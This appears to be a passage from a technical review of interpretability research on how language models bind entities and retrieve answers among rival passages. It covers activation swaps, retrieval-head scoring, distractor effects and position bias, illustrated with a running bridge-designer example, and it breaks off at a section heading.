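Researchers have induced the same wrong answer by editing the tag at the attribute, the tag at the entity, or the pointer at the answer position. Changing the attention weights of a few heads also makes that answer more likely. Any of these changes could explain why an unedited model names Tomas. The swaps show that a changed state is enough to redirect the answer, but they don't show that errors in unedited models begin with such a change.

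Feng and Steinhardt's results suggest another possible cause. When they moved a country's state to a later position, its capital's score rose regardless of which person the question was about. They considered this a bias separate from binding and corrected for it in their accuracy scores. Without that correction, a model answering on its own could bind Marta to Alder properly and still answer "Tomas" because his passage comes later.

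The choice of prompts also limits what these experiments can show about natural errors. LLaMA-30b answered at least 99% of Feng and Steinhardt's main prompts correctly before they changed anything. Prakash and colleagues used only stories that the model had answered correctly, and selected only models that scored above 80% on their task, which excluded Llama-3.1-8B at 45% or less. Llama3.2-3B would be better for studying natural errors because it chose the wrong object in 29% of Oh and Demberg's prompts. Researchers could check whether its tags or its pointer were wrong in those cases and whether correcting them fixed the answer. Probes sometimes find the right binding even when the model answers incorrectly, which suggests that the tags are not always wrong.

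Most of these prompts also contain only two or three pairs, and *Mixing Mechanisms* reports that retrieval by order becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists.

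## Activation-swapping experiments on long lists of similar entities

A model can distinguish two or three pairs by their order alone, but a search system may supply ten or twenty passages with a question. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger gave models lists of up to 20 similar items. Retrieval by order worked well at both ends of a long list but poorly in the middle, where it often led to a neighbouring item. For items in the middle, the models depended on two other mechanisms to find the right name.

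### Three mechanisms

Suppose a prompt lists 20 bridges with their designers, the Alder Bridge is seventh, and the question asks who designed it. By the middle layers, the state at "by" could contain three kinds of information that lead to Marta:

- The **positional mechanism** stores the bridge's place in the list and retrieves the seventh designer. The ordering IDs and lookbacks in the earlier swapping experiments work this way.
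- The **lexical mechanism** stores the word "Alder" and retrieves the designer stated together with it.
- The **reflexive mechanism** stores a pointer to "Marta" and retrieves her name by following it, provided the name occurs in the prompt.

The reflexive mechanism works even when the state at "Marta" can't yet hold anything about Alder, as in "Marta Klein designed the Alder Bridge". The state at "Alder" can contain a pointer back to Marta. When the question mentions Alder again, the model copies this pointer from the first "Alder" and passes it to the answer position, then uses it to retrieve her name.

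Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this route by blocking attention in Gemma-2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters. On questions whose answer came first in its clause, they stopped the repeated word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and to the token after it. Accuracy fell to 6%, and the block had the most effect in layers 8 to 12. When the answer came later in the clause, accuracy was still 90% after they blocked the repeated word's attention to all the listed entities in every layer. The lexical mechanism doesn't need this lookup because the question already contains the word "Alder".

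### Making the mechanisms disagree

In an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms lead to the same name, so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore built pairs of prompts for which the mechanisms predict different names. A bridge version with four items could look like this:

| Place in list | Original prompt | Other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder: Marta | Birch: Marta |
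| 2 | Birch: Tomas | Alder: Elena |
| 3 | Cedar: Elena | Cedar: Tomas |
| 4 | Elm: Paulo | Elm: Paulo |
| Bridge in the question | Elm | Alder |
| Right answer | Paulo | Elena |

The researcher copies the residual stream at "by" from the other prompt into the original one, at the last layer before the model retrieves a name. The copied state could contain the position "second", the word "Alder" and a pointer to "Elena". Under the positional mechanism, the model should answer "Tomas", the second designer in the original prompt. Under the lexical mechanism, it should answer "Marta", who designed the Alder Bridge in that prompt. Under the reflexive mechanism, it should answer "Elena", whose name also appears there. If the copied state has no effect, the model answers "Paulo".

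An answer of "Elena" could also mean that the copied state already contained her name. To check this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a name that was missing from the original prompt, as if the other prompt had named Ingrid instead of Elena. The model did not give the missing name when they copied the state at the usual layer, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The earlier state must therefore have held a pointer, which the model could not use because the name was not in the original prompt. It relied on position instead, and its answers scattered around the place that position indicated.

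### The middle of the list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran the swaps on nine instruction-tuned models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine answered questions about objects in boxes and musicians at a festival. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B also did eight other tasks, on subjects such as laboratory experiments and Python dictionaries.

In lists of 20 items, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone when it pointed to the first or last item. In the middle of the list, it explained only about 20% of Gemma-2-2B's answers. The other two mechanisms were stronger there, and their shares depended on word order within the item. The lexical mechanism had the larger share when the answer came last, as in "The Alder Bridge was designed by Marta Klein", and the reflexive mechanism did when the answer came first.

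Some answers matched none of the three predictions. These became rarer with distance from the list entry that position indicated. If position indicated the tenth bridge, for example, the model might name the designer of the ninth or eleventh. This pattern held across the nine models, although position was more effective in larger Qwen models.

The number of items seems to matter more than the length of the prompt. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the lists from 3 items to 20, position became less effective in the middle. Padding the shorter lists with neutral sentences to match the length of the 20-item list changed the results only slightly. Overlap between the model's internal states may explain why position became less effective. Probes could easily identify the places of the first and last items, but the states for middle items overlapped, especially in longer lists.

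### A formula for the mixture

Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarized these results in a formula for the logit of each candidate. For the bridges, let $Y_i$ be the logit of the designer in item $i$, and let $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ be the items to which the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point. Then

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

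The first term is a bell curve centred on the item that position indicates, so nearby items also gain. The other terms add support to a single item each, since $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The lexical and reflexive weights can differ from place to place in the list. The width of the bell curve also varies, as a quadratic function of the place in a list of $n$ items:

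$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\Big(\frac{i_P}{n}\Big)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma$$

An example with invented values shows how much the width matters. Suppose the question is about the tenth of 20 bridges, all three mechanisms point to the right item, and $w_{\text{pos}} = 20$. The designer comes last in each sentence, so for simplicity let the reflexive weight be zero.

| Width | Lexical weight | Logit lead over a neighbour | Odds against that neighbour | Right designer's share among all 20 |
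|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.14 | 23 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 0 | 0.14 | 1.15 to 1 | 17% |
| 3 | 3 | 3.14 | 23 to 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 1.9 to 1 | 25% |

With a width of 1, the curve's height is 0.399 at the correct item and 0.242 at the next one. Multiplying the difference by 20 gives a lead of 3.14, or odds of $e^{3.14}$, about 23 to 1. With a width of 3, the heights are 0.133 and 0.126, so the correct designer is barely ahead. A lexical weight of 3 restores the lead, but a weight of 0.5 leaves the neighbour with about a third of the pair's combined probability.

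None of the mechanisms points to the wrong bridge in this example. The right designer has the highest logit in every row, so a model that always picks the top candidate would answer correctly. But when the lead is 0.14, any other influence that adds 0.2 to a neighbour's logit produces a wrong-passage answer, while the same addition would not change the answer if the lead were 3.14.

### How well the formula fits

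To fit the formula, Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran 150 swaps for each of the 8,000 combinations of places the three mechanisms could point to. They averaged the model's probabilities for each combination, learned the weights from 70% of the averages and kept the rest for validation and testing. They used Jensen-Shannon similarity, which ranges from 0 to 1, to measure how closely the predicted probabilities matched the actual ones.

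For Gemma-2-2B on the festival task, the average similarity was 0.95. Putting all the probability on the item that position indicated scored only 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for a uniform guess across the list. This strict positional account is easy to beat because it allows no uncertainty. A positional account that could spread probability to neighbouring items scored between 0.69 and 0.84 on its own, depending on where the answer came in its item. More than half of the improvement over the strict account therefore comes from this spread. When the answer came last, leaving out the lexical term lowered the score from 0.94 to 0.75, while leaving out the reflexive term lowered it only to 0.92.

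The formula also fitted Qwen2.5-7B well, with scores between 0.92 and 0.95 on two tasks. But it predicts averages over many prompts, so it can't explain why a model got a particular question wrong. It also adds the three signals together, although they partly interact. The lexical signal grew stronger when it pointed near the positional one and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive one.

### Adding filler

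Gur-Arieh and colleagues also tested Gemma-2-2B on the task about objects in boxes with the list items spread further apart. They put neutral sentences such as "this is a known fact" between the items, with up to 500 tokens from one item to the next.

The mixture hardly changed at first, even when the text became ten times as long. With more filler, the lexical signal weakened, and position and the misses around it accounted for slightly more of the answers, although position itself became less precise. With 10,000 added tokens, the positional signal had almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except at the first item, but it remained stronger in the second half. In the example above, this would be like the lexical weight falling from 3 to 0.5 while the curve stays wide, which makes a neighbour almost as likely as the right designer.

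Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why models often miss information in the middle of long prompts. Attention that favours early and late text could produce a similar pattern, and the filler test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The filler was also easier to ignore than real text would be, because the researchers chose sentences with no entities to track.

### Neighbour errors when the contents change

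Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found neighbour errors with a different kind of intervention. Their prompts describe the contents of seven boxes and then give commands to put objects in, take them out or move them. They trained probes on the model's states to read whether an object was in a box, and then erased the information the probes used from those states.

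In one experiment on CodeLlama-13B, they erased this information at the name of an object that a command had just added to a box. The model left out the new object, as intended, but it also often got the box's original contents wrong. In about 80% of these errors, it named an object one position away from the target. In another 10%, it listed objects from the start of the prompt, and the rest followed no clear pattern. Random guessing would pick neighbours far less often, because at most two of the roughly eight objects in such a prompt can be next to the target.

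Tang and colleagues also describe errors that occurred without any intervention. After a single command to remove an object, CodeLlama-13B gave exactly the right contents for only 32% of non-empty boxes. Some wrong answers still included the removed object, and others named the right objects but added some from adjacent boxes. This suggests that the model can confuse neighbouring boxes even when its states haven't been edited, but Tang and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The model's first object was right 84% of the time, so the neighbours' objects usually came after a correct one.

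The same experiments showed another way a rival passage can interfere. In some prompts, a hat was in Box 3 and the command was "Remove the hat from Box 0", which should change nothing. CodeLlama-13B omitted the hat from Box 3's contents in 84% of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49%. The models had marked the hat as removed without linking the mark to a box. Erasing the mark restored the hat in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures and 59% of Llama-3.1-70B's. In the bridge example, a passage saying that Marta Klein had left the Cedar Bridge project might also lower her logit as the designer of the Alder Bridge.

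This spillover was stronger for boxes near the one in the question, much like the blur around a position. But when Tang and colleagues put two solved examples at the start of the prompt, the effect of distance largely disappeared in CodeLlama-13B, though it remained in Gemma-2-9B. The formula's weights might therefore also depend on how a prompt introduces the task.

### Binding against repetition and bias

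A model can also ignore the binding and repeat the most recent candidate. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, compared these possibilities using short texts about two people. In one, the first sentence refers to a technician as "they" and the second refers to a customer as "she". The last sentence returns to the technician and leaves a blank for the pronoun. A model that uses the binding would fill in "they", one that repeats the latest pronoun would fill in "she", and one that follows the stereotype of a technician would fill in "he".

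The sentence about the customer acts like a short competing passage. Adding one such sentence lowered accuracy on a choice between three pronouns from 90% to 49% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 93% to 82% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Trinley and colleagues studied ten models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In six of the smaller ones, they searched the residual stream for directions that, when swapped between prompts, changed the answer as each explanation predicted. They found such directions for repetition, binding and stereotype. The repetition directions were distinct, but the binding and stereotype directions overlapped, which they attribute to shared copying heads. In OLMo-2-7B, removing 11 heads that copied the pronoun linked to the occupation lowered accuracy from 80% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads made no difference.

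They then fitted a mixture formula like the one for long lists, with one term each for binding, repetition and stereotype. The similarity between its predictions and the models' actual probabilities ranged from 0.915 to 0.995. Leaving out the binding term usually made little difference, and in OLMo-2-13B it raised the similarity from 0.953 to 0.975. In most models, leaving out the repetition and stereotype terms together lowered the similarity most. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it fell from 0.915 to 0.700.

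Trinley and colleagues conclude that the models rely mainly on repetition and stereotype. However, high scores are easier to reach with three possible answers than with 20. Binding alone scored at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models, so the scores don't clearly separate the explanations. The result may also depend on the use of pronouns, because models strongly associate certain pronouns with certain occupations but have no comparable association between an invented bridge and its designer.

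Repeating the most recent name could still cause errors about the bridges, but longer lists can distinguish these errors from those caused by an imprecise representation of position. A model that repeats the most recent name should answer with the last designer in the list, wherever the Alder Bridge appears. If the model instead represents position imprecisely, it should name the designer of a bridge next to the Alder Bridge in the list. With only two passages, both explanations predict "Tomas" when the Birch Bridge comes second.

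### Varied passages and unedited errors

Gur-Arieh and colleagues partly tested whether their results depend on wording. For the boxes and festival tasks, they wrote 12 versions of each sentence, such as "was left in box" and "ended up in box", and chose one at random for every item. The results for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B stayed the same. But each item was still a single clause with its entities close together. They did not test passages that vary widely in length or that give the name several sentences after the bridge. It is also unclear what a model would count to track position in such passages. If one passage mentions three bridges, the model might count passages, bridges or designers, and each count would lead to a different name.

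A larger gap is that the experiments do not establish how often errors occur in unedited prompts. They show which mistakes a weak lexical or reflexive signal would allow. The swaps make the three mechanisms point to different names, but in a normal prompt all three should point to the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional mechanism point to the same name as the lexical or the reflexive mechanism, Gemma-2-2B consistently gave that name. In their attention-blocking tests, the model's accuracy before any blocking was 98%.

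Models sometimes choose the wrong entity even when their activations haven't been edited. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested models that act through tools such as email and calendar programs. Every model family sometimes applied the right tool to the wrong item, as when a model sent an email to the wrong Alex, and none chose the wrong tool. However, some requests were ambiguous, such as one to delete an old launch plan when there were several. The study also recorded only the models' behavior, so it can't show whether position, wording or something else misled them.

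The eight-pair lists of Ravulapalli and colleagues would allow a more direct check, because the model answers without intervention. The score covers 25 possible answers, only eight of which appear in the list, so a wrong answer from another pair is easy to distinguish from one that isn't in the prompt. If the position is blurred, most wrong answers should come from adjacent pairs, especially when the question is about the middle of the list. If the errors come from repetition, they should come from the last pair, and if binding is lost completely, they should be spread across all the pairs.

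## Attention measurements when passages offer rival answers

Swapping internal states shows what could lead a model to the wrong name. To study unedited prompts, researchers measure how much attention a model gives the target passage when other text offers rival answers. They first need to find the attention heads that fetch answers from the prompt, since most heads in a large model do other things.

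### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a short sentence, the needle, in a long text and asked a question that only the needle answered. They count a token as copied by a head if two conditions hold while the model writes that token. The position that the head attends to most must lie inside the needle, and it must contain the same token. With $g_h$ for the set of tokens that head $h$ copies and $k$ for the tokens of the needle,

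$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model and called heads that averaged above 0.1 retrieval heads. Only 3% to 6% qualified. Switching off the top 50 made the models fail most needle tests, while switching off random heads did much less harm. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, have since used these heads to train models for long prompts.

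A head with a high score copies reliably, but it can still copy the wrong entity. Wu and colleagues made each needle unique and unrelated to the text around it. In a bridge version of the test, "Marta" would be the only designer's name in the prompt. A head that attends only to the designer of the Alder Bridge and a head that attends to any designer would both attend to "Marta" and get the same score. Their attention would differ only if the prompt also named Tomas. Other heads may also determine which entity a retrieval head copies. In the store sentences, the name movers copied whichever name the S-inhibition heads directed them to.

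Wu and colleagues found that models with no heads disabled sometimes answered with irrelevant content from the long text. In these cases, the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong part of the text. When a model made up an answer, these heads mostly attended to the first token of the prompt. Attention might help distinguish wrong-passage answers from invented ones, but Wu and colleagues didn't count these cases, and their texts weren't designed to contain rival answers.

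### Scoring heads by the question

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measure attention while the model processes the question, before it writes anything. For a question $q$ and a target passage $D$, a head's score is the total attention that it sends from a question token to the passage, averaged over the question's tokens:

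$$\text{QRscore}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\,\sum_{j \in D} a_{tj}$$

A head can score highly without copying any words. The researchers also replaced the needle test with about 70 questions on long chat histories, where the rest of the prompt more closely resembles the relevant part. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by the new score were also in the top 32 by the original score. Switching off the new top 32 caused almost complete failure on the needle test, a much larger effect than switching off the original top 32.

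Measuring attention at the question makes sense if, as Oskin's tests suggested, part of the choice happens at the second "Alder". But the score doesn't compare the target passage with a particular rival. A head that gives 0.4 of its attention to each bridge's passage gets the same score as one that gives 0.4 to the Alder passage and almost nothing to the Birch passage. *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking* (2025) instead scores how strongly a head favours the right document over "hard negatives", which are wrong documents among a search system's top 100 results. This contrastive score would rank the second head higher, but it is designed to find heads for ranking documents, so it doesn't measure what a head contributes to the answer.

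### Scoring heads by what they write

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, score that contribution directly. Their method, LOCOS, is for cases where the word a head attends to differs from the word it promotes. In their example, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and promotes "Yuki", the name of the person in the same sentence. Similarly, in "Marta Klein designed the Alder Bridge", a head could attend to "Bridge" and promote "Marta". The original retrieval score would miss this head because the two tokens don't match.

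LOCOS splits direct logit attribution by the position that the head reads. If $u$ is the direction in the unembedding matrix that stands for the correct token, a head's contribution from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = a_j\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u$$

The method adds up these contributions over the needle and subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the other text. A head that attends strongly to the needle but writes something unrelated to the answer therefore scores close to zero.

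To test the heads, Gema and colleagues replaced their queries with an average query, so that where the heads attended no longer depended on the question. They scored Qwen3-8B's answers by word overlap with the correct ones, on questions that share few words with the needle. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads lowered the score from 0.401 to zero, while disabling the top 50 heads by Wu and colleagues' measure lowered it to 0.292. A version of LOCOS that used attention alone lowered it to 0.148, so measuring what the heads write improved the selection in this model. In Gemma-3-27B, however, disabling the heads selected by the attention-only version did more damage than disabling those selected by full LOCOS.

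Disabling the LOCOS heads also reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 62% to 20% on BABILong, a test where a model has to follow an object through a story that mentions each possible location many times. For some other combinations of model and task, the original retrieval heads mattered more.

LOCOS scores heads only on prompts the model answered correctly, and only by their effect on the correct token. A head that wrote the correct answer, "Marta", on easy prompts and the rival, "Tomas", on hard ones could still rank near the top. To study wrong-passage answers, researchers would also have to measure the same head's effect on the rival's name. Gema and colleagues note that related distractors elsewhere in the prompt can lower the scores of heads that match meaning broadly, so the method may miss some heads that rivals affect.

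### How rivals take attention

Every token that matches the query takes some of a head's attention away from the evidence. If the evidence has an attention score of $s^*$ before the softmax and every other token $j$ has a score of $s_j$, the evidence receives the share

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 5, such as "Marta" in the Alder passage. The other scores in this table are also invented:

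| Other tokens in the prompt | Share on the evidence |
|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens at −3 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 filler tokens at −3 and one rival at 5 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 filler tokens at −3 and three rivals at 5 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 filler tokens at −3 and one rival at 3 | 0.68 |
| 10,000 filler tokens at −3 | 0.23 |

A rival that matches as well as the evidence receives as much attention as $e^8$, or nearly 3,000, filler tokens. The rival with a score of 3 is more like "Tomas", whose passage matches the question except for the name of the bridge. One such rival reduces the evidence's share of attention only slightly, but ten would reduce it to 0.37.

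The share of a head's attention on the right name doesn't determine whether the head favours that name over others. With three equal rivals, each of the four names gets 0.23 of the attention, so the head supports them all equally. In a second head, with 10,000 filler tokens, the right name, "Marta", also gets 0.23, but the head still clearly favours it because no other token gets even a thousandth of the attention.

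### Rivals for the same key

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, compared filler with rival statements in five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The surrounding text was either neutral filler, such as random numbers or a repeated sentence, or rival statements in the same format. The keys in those statements, such as "river", came at random from a list of 51 nouns.

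Neutral text barely reduced accuracy, and Qwen2.5-1.5B still gave the right code at least 96% of the time in prompts of 32,000 tokens. With competing statements, it gave the right code 11% to 21% of the time in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

Because the keys were random, some of the competing statements gave a second code for the river, and these did most of the damage. Liu measured the loss as the fall in the natural logarithm of the correct code's probability, compared with a prompt that contained only the evidence and the question. A loss of 0.7 means that the correct code became half as likely, and a loss of 2.3 means that it became a tenth as likely. The table covers prompts of up to 2,048 tokens. Its last two columns give the share of the variance in loss that attention on the evidence and prompt length each explained on their own:

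| Model | Mean loss, no rival for the same key | Mean loss, at least one | Explained by attention | Explained by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.18 | 1.81 | 35% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.02 | 2.24 | 58% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.02 | 1.38 | 41% | 7% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.06 | 2.80 | 35% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.34 | 3.24 | 45% | 8% |

Unlike a second bridge, a second code for the river contradicts the evidence, just as a passage claiming that Tomas Reyes designed the Alder Bridge would. Nothing in the wording shows which code is correct, so with one rival code a reader could only guess and would be right about half the time. Much of the lost accuracy may therefore come from questions that the prompt doesn't give enough information to answer.

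The bridge passages have the same format but different keys, and rivals of this kind had little effect. The models were right 97% to 100% of the time when no other statement gave a code for the river, even though competing statements were common. Prompts of 512 tokens contained an average of 0.8 rivals for the same key, which implies about 40 competing statements in total. In a separate test, Liu added up to five statements with other keys, and their number explained at most 0.3% of the variance in loss.

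Every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one rival for the same key, so the experiment couldn't isolate the effect of format in long prompts. The template may also make the task easier than the bridge question. "River" comes directly before "is", so an induction head that matches two words can find the right statement. In the bridge prompt, the match would have to reach back five words to "Alder".

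### Attention as a predictor

Liu measured attention in 126,473 trials, using the eight heads in each model that attended most to the evidence when the prompt contained only the evidence and the question. In that short prompt, the evidence received 51% to 77% of these heads' attention, depending on the model. With competing statements, it received 17% to 31%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the evidence's share of attention fell to about 35%, then rose steeply.

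The logarithm of this share explained 35% to 58% of the variance in loss, compared with 2% to 8% for the logarithm of length. The lengths ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limited how much variance length could explain. But in prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, attention still explained 32% of the variance for Qwen2.5-1.5B, and length only 2%.

The prediction holds mostly for the contradictory prompts. When there was no rival for the same key, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance, partly because the losses were small. The result is therefore much weaker for prompts like the one about the bridges. Liu's loss also depends only on the probability of the correct code, so it doesn't show how often a model would have given a rival's code instead of something else.

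### Passages from a search system

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) used more natural rivals in *THE FIRST DROP OF INK*. They took questions from four question-answering datasets and mixed the passage containing the answer with other passages. Some were hard distractors, Wikipedia passages that a search method found relevant but that don't contain the answer. The rest were simple filler or random Wikipedia passages. The researchers shuffled all the passages because position also affects attention and could otherwise favour one kind.

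Accuracy fell fastest as the first hard distractors were added. On one dataset, with 128,000-token prompts for Qwen2.5-7B, the share of hard distractors rose from zero to 100%. The first 10% caused 58% of the total drop in accuracy, compared with the 10% expected if every hard distractor did equal harm.

Gao and colleagues explain this with margins, the gap between the average attention scores of tokens in the target passage and tokens in a distractor. They measured margins on retrieval heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which they chose by their attention from the question to the target passage. The margin was about 7 to 10 for filler but only 2 to 3 for hard distractors. The two margins differed by an average of 5.83, so a token in a hard distractor received about $e^{5.83}$, or 340, times as much attention as a filler token.

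Let $T_g$ be the number of tokens in the target passage, $T_d$ the number in all the distractors, and $p$ the share of those that are hard. Leaving out the question and instructions, the target passage's share of attention is roughly

$$a^*(p) = \frac{T_g}{T_g + (1-p)\,T_d\,e^{-\Delta_e} + p\,T_d\,e^{-\Delta_h}}$$

where $\Delta_e$ is the margin for filler and $\Delta_h$ the margin for hard distractors. (The original derivation drops the factor $T_g$, which doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of distractor.) With a target passage of 125 tokens, 128,000 distractor tokens and margins of 8.3 and 2.5, the share is 0.80 without hard distractors. It falls to 0.10 when a tenth of the distractors are hard and to 0.01 when all of them are.

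The formula assumes that all tokens in a passage attract equal attention, although a head may attend mainly to a name. One experiment by Gao and colleagues also fits the formula poorly. They shortened prompts from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens, removing hard distractors in one series and random passages in the other. If random passages attract as little attention as filler, then under the formula, removing hard distractors should raise accuracy much more than removing random passages. But accuracy rose by nearly the same amount in both series. Either random Wikipedia passages attract more attention than filler does, or length itself lowers accuracy in these prompts, an effect Liu didn't find with neutral text.

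Hard distractors also don't always name a rival entity. For example, a passage could be about the Alder Bridge without naming a designer. Gao and colleagues scored only whether the answers were right, so the drop in accuracy may partly reflect refusals and invented names as well as names taken from the wrong passage.

### Many near-matches

The evidence has to outscore the strongest distractor as well as the average one. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, model the distractors' scores as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The highest of $N$ scores then grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is about $3.0\sigma$ for 100 distractors and $4.3\sigma$ for 10,000. If the evidence's score stays fixed, adding distractors will eventually produce one that outscores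 it. Their measurements in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B showed that real attention doesn't follow a bell curve exactly, so the formula is only a rough guide.

One of their experiments resembles the bridge case in a long prompt. It used 300 records totaling about 20,000 tokens, each stating a fact about a fictional character, such as the name of a castle. When all the records had the same format but described different characters, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 88.9% of questions correctly, compared with 100% when the other records were unrelated. GPT-4.1 scored 96.7%.

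These percentages represent about four errors in 36 answers for Claude and two in 60 for GPT-4.1. More than a third of the calls to Claude failed, and the failed calls may have included harder questions. GPT-4.1 cited the correct record every time, even when its answer was wrong. In another condition, the records had the same format and the characters also shared a surname. That should have been at least as hard, but Claude made no errors in 32 answers. The models may also have known some answers from training, since the characters came from famous books.

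Ghaffari and colleagues also gave Gemma-3-4B a secret code among 50 other sentences and replaced some of those sentences with exact copies that stated a different code. They ran 15 trials for each number of copies. The last row of the table gives the accuracy expected from picking one of the codes at random:

| Copies with a different code | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
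| Observed accuracy | 100% | 67% | 33% | 40% | 7% | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| Random choice | 100% | 50% | 33% | 25% | 17% | 9% | 5% | 2% |

Random guessing gives almost the same curve, including the steep early drop they point to. The copies gave different codes for the same key, and nothing in their wording showed which was right. When the other sentences used a different label, such as "backup code", the model always answered correctly. This agrees with Liu's result for rivals with other keys, which also came from fairly short prompts.

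The clearest sign that models choose a rival answer comes from a small test on GPT-4o. Researchers hid a fact in a novel, along with similar sentences that stated other values. GPT-4o answered correctly in all ten trials with 100 surrounding sentences, and in eight of ten trials at each of the longer lengths (300, 500 and 1,000 sentences). All six wrong answers were values from the rival sentences. But GPT-4o's attention can't be inspected, so the test can't link those errors to particular attention heads.

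### Does low attention cause the error?

In Oh and Demberg's short prompts, changing the attention of a few heads strongly promoted the wrong object. Lost attention could plausibly cause errors in longer prompts too, but the studies of rival statements provide little direct evidence of this. Gao and colleagues tried to concentrate Llama-3.1-8B's attention on the highest-scoring tokens by lowering the softmax temperature. Accuracy fell, although the target passage should have gained attention. They changed the temperature across the whole model, which had not been trained with that setting, so the experiment doesn't test whether more attention from retrieval heads alone would help.

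Liu measured attention and loss in the same run without changing either, and therefore calls the evidence "predictive, not causal". If a model has already selected Tomas by the time it reaches "by", its heads may attend less to Marta as a result, which would make low attention to the right passage a consequence of the error.

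## Why early and late passages are favoured

A model that answers with the right designer when the Alder passage comes first may fail when the same passage comes tenth. The model could attend less to the Alder passage in tenth place, or it could answer from a rival passage because that passage comes early or late. Most experiments test only whether the answer was right, which doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

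### The position curve

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, used 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each prompt contained 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which held the answer. The others were the passages that a search system ranked as most relevant among those without the answer. The researchers moved the target passage from place to place and counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer. The table shows accuracy with 20 passages:

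| Model | 1st place | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6% | 57.4% | 55.3% | 52.5% | 55.0% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy formed a U-shaped curve, highest when the answer was in an early or late passage. At its lowest point, the model did worse than the 56.1% it scored from memory, without any passages. Claude-1.3's curve was almost flat. Llama-2-7B favoured only late passages, while the larger Llama-2 models favoured both early and late ones.

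The curve remained when Liu and colleagues shuffled the other passages or replaced them with random ones. They also put the question both before and after the passages, so that the models could use it while processing each passage. This made the models almost perfect at looking up values in lists of random keys, but hardly changed the curve for the Wikipedia questions.

### Current models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, ran a similar 20-passage test on newer models. On 500 English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original test. Most models still did better at the ends than in the middle, but GPT-5.2's gap amounts to only about ten questions. Some gaps were larger in other languages, such as 6.2 points for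 DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic. Position made less difference for DeepSeek-V3.2 and V4 when they wrote out long reasoning before answering.

The comparison with 2023 probably overstates the improvement, because Li and colleagues drew the other passages at random. This makes the right passage easier to find than it would be among passages chosen for relevance.

The shape of the curve also depends on the task. *HELMET* (2024) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that models generally favoured the text nearest the end. In long prompts, they often did better with the answer in the middle than at the start. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested questions about images, using passages from a search system. Early passages had the advantage, and accuracy did not recover toward the end in five of six combinations of model and dataset. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026)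 tested rules at five places in a file and detected no curve, although the test could have missed a small one.

### The causal mask and early tokens

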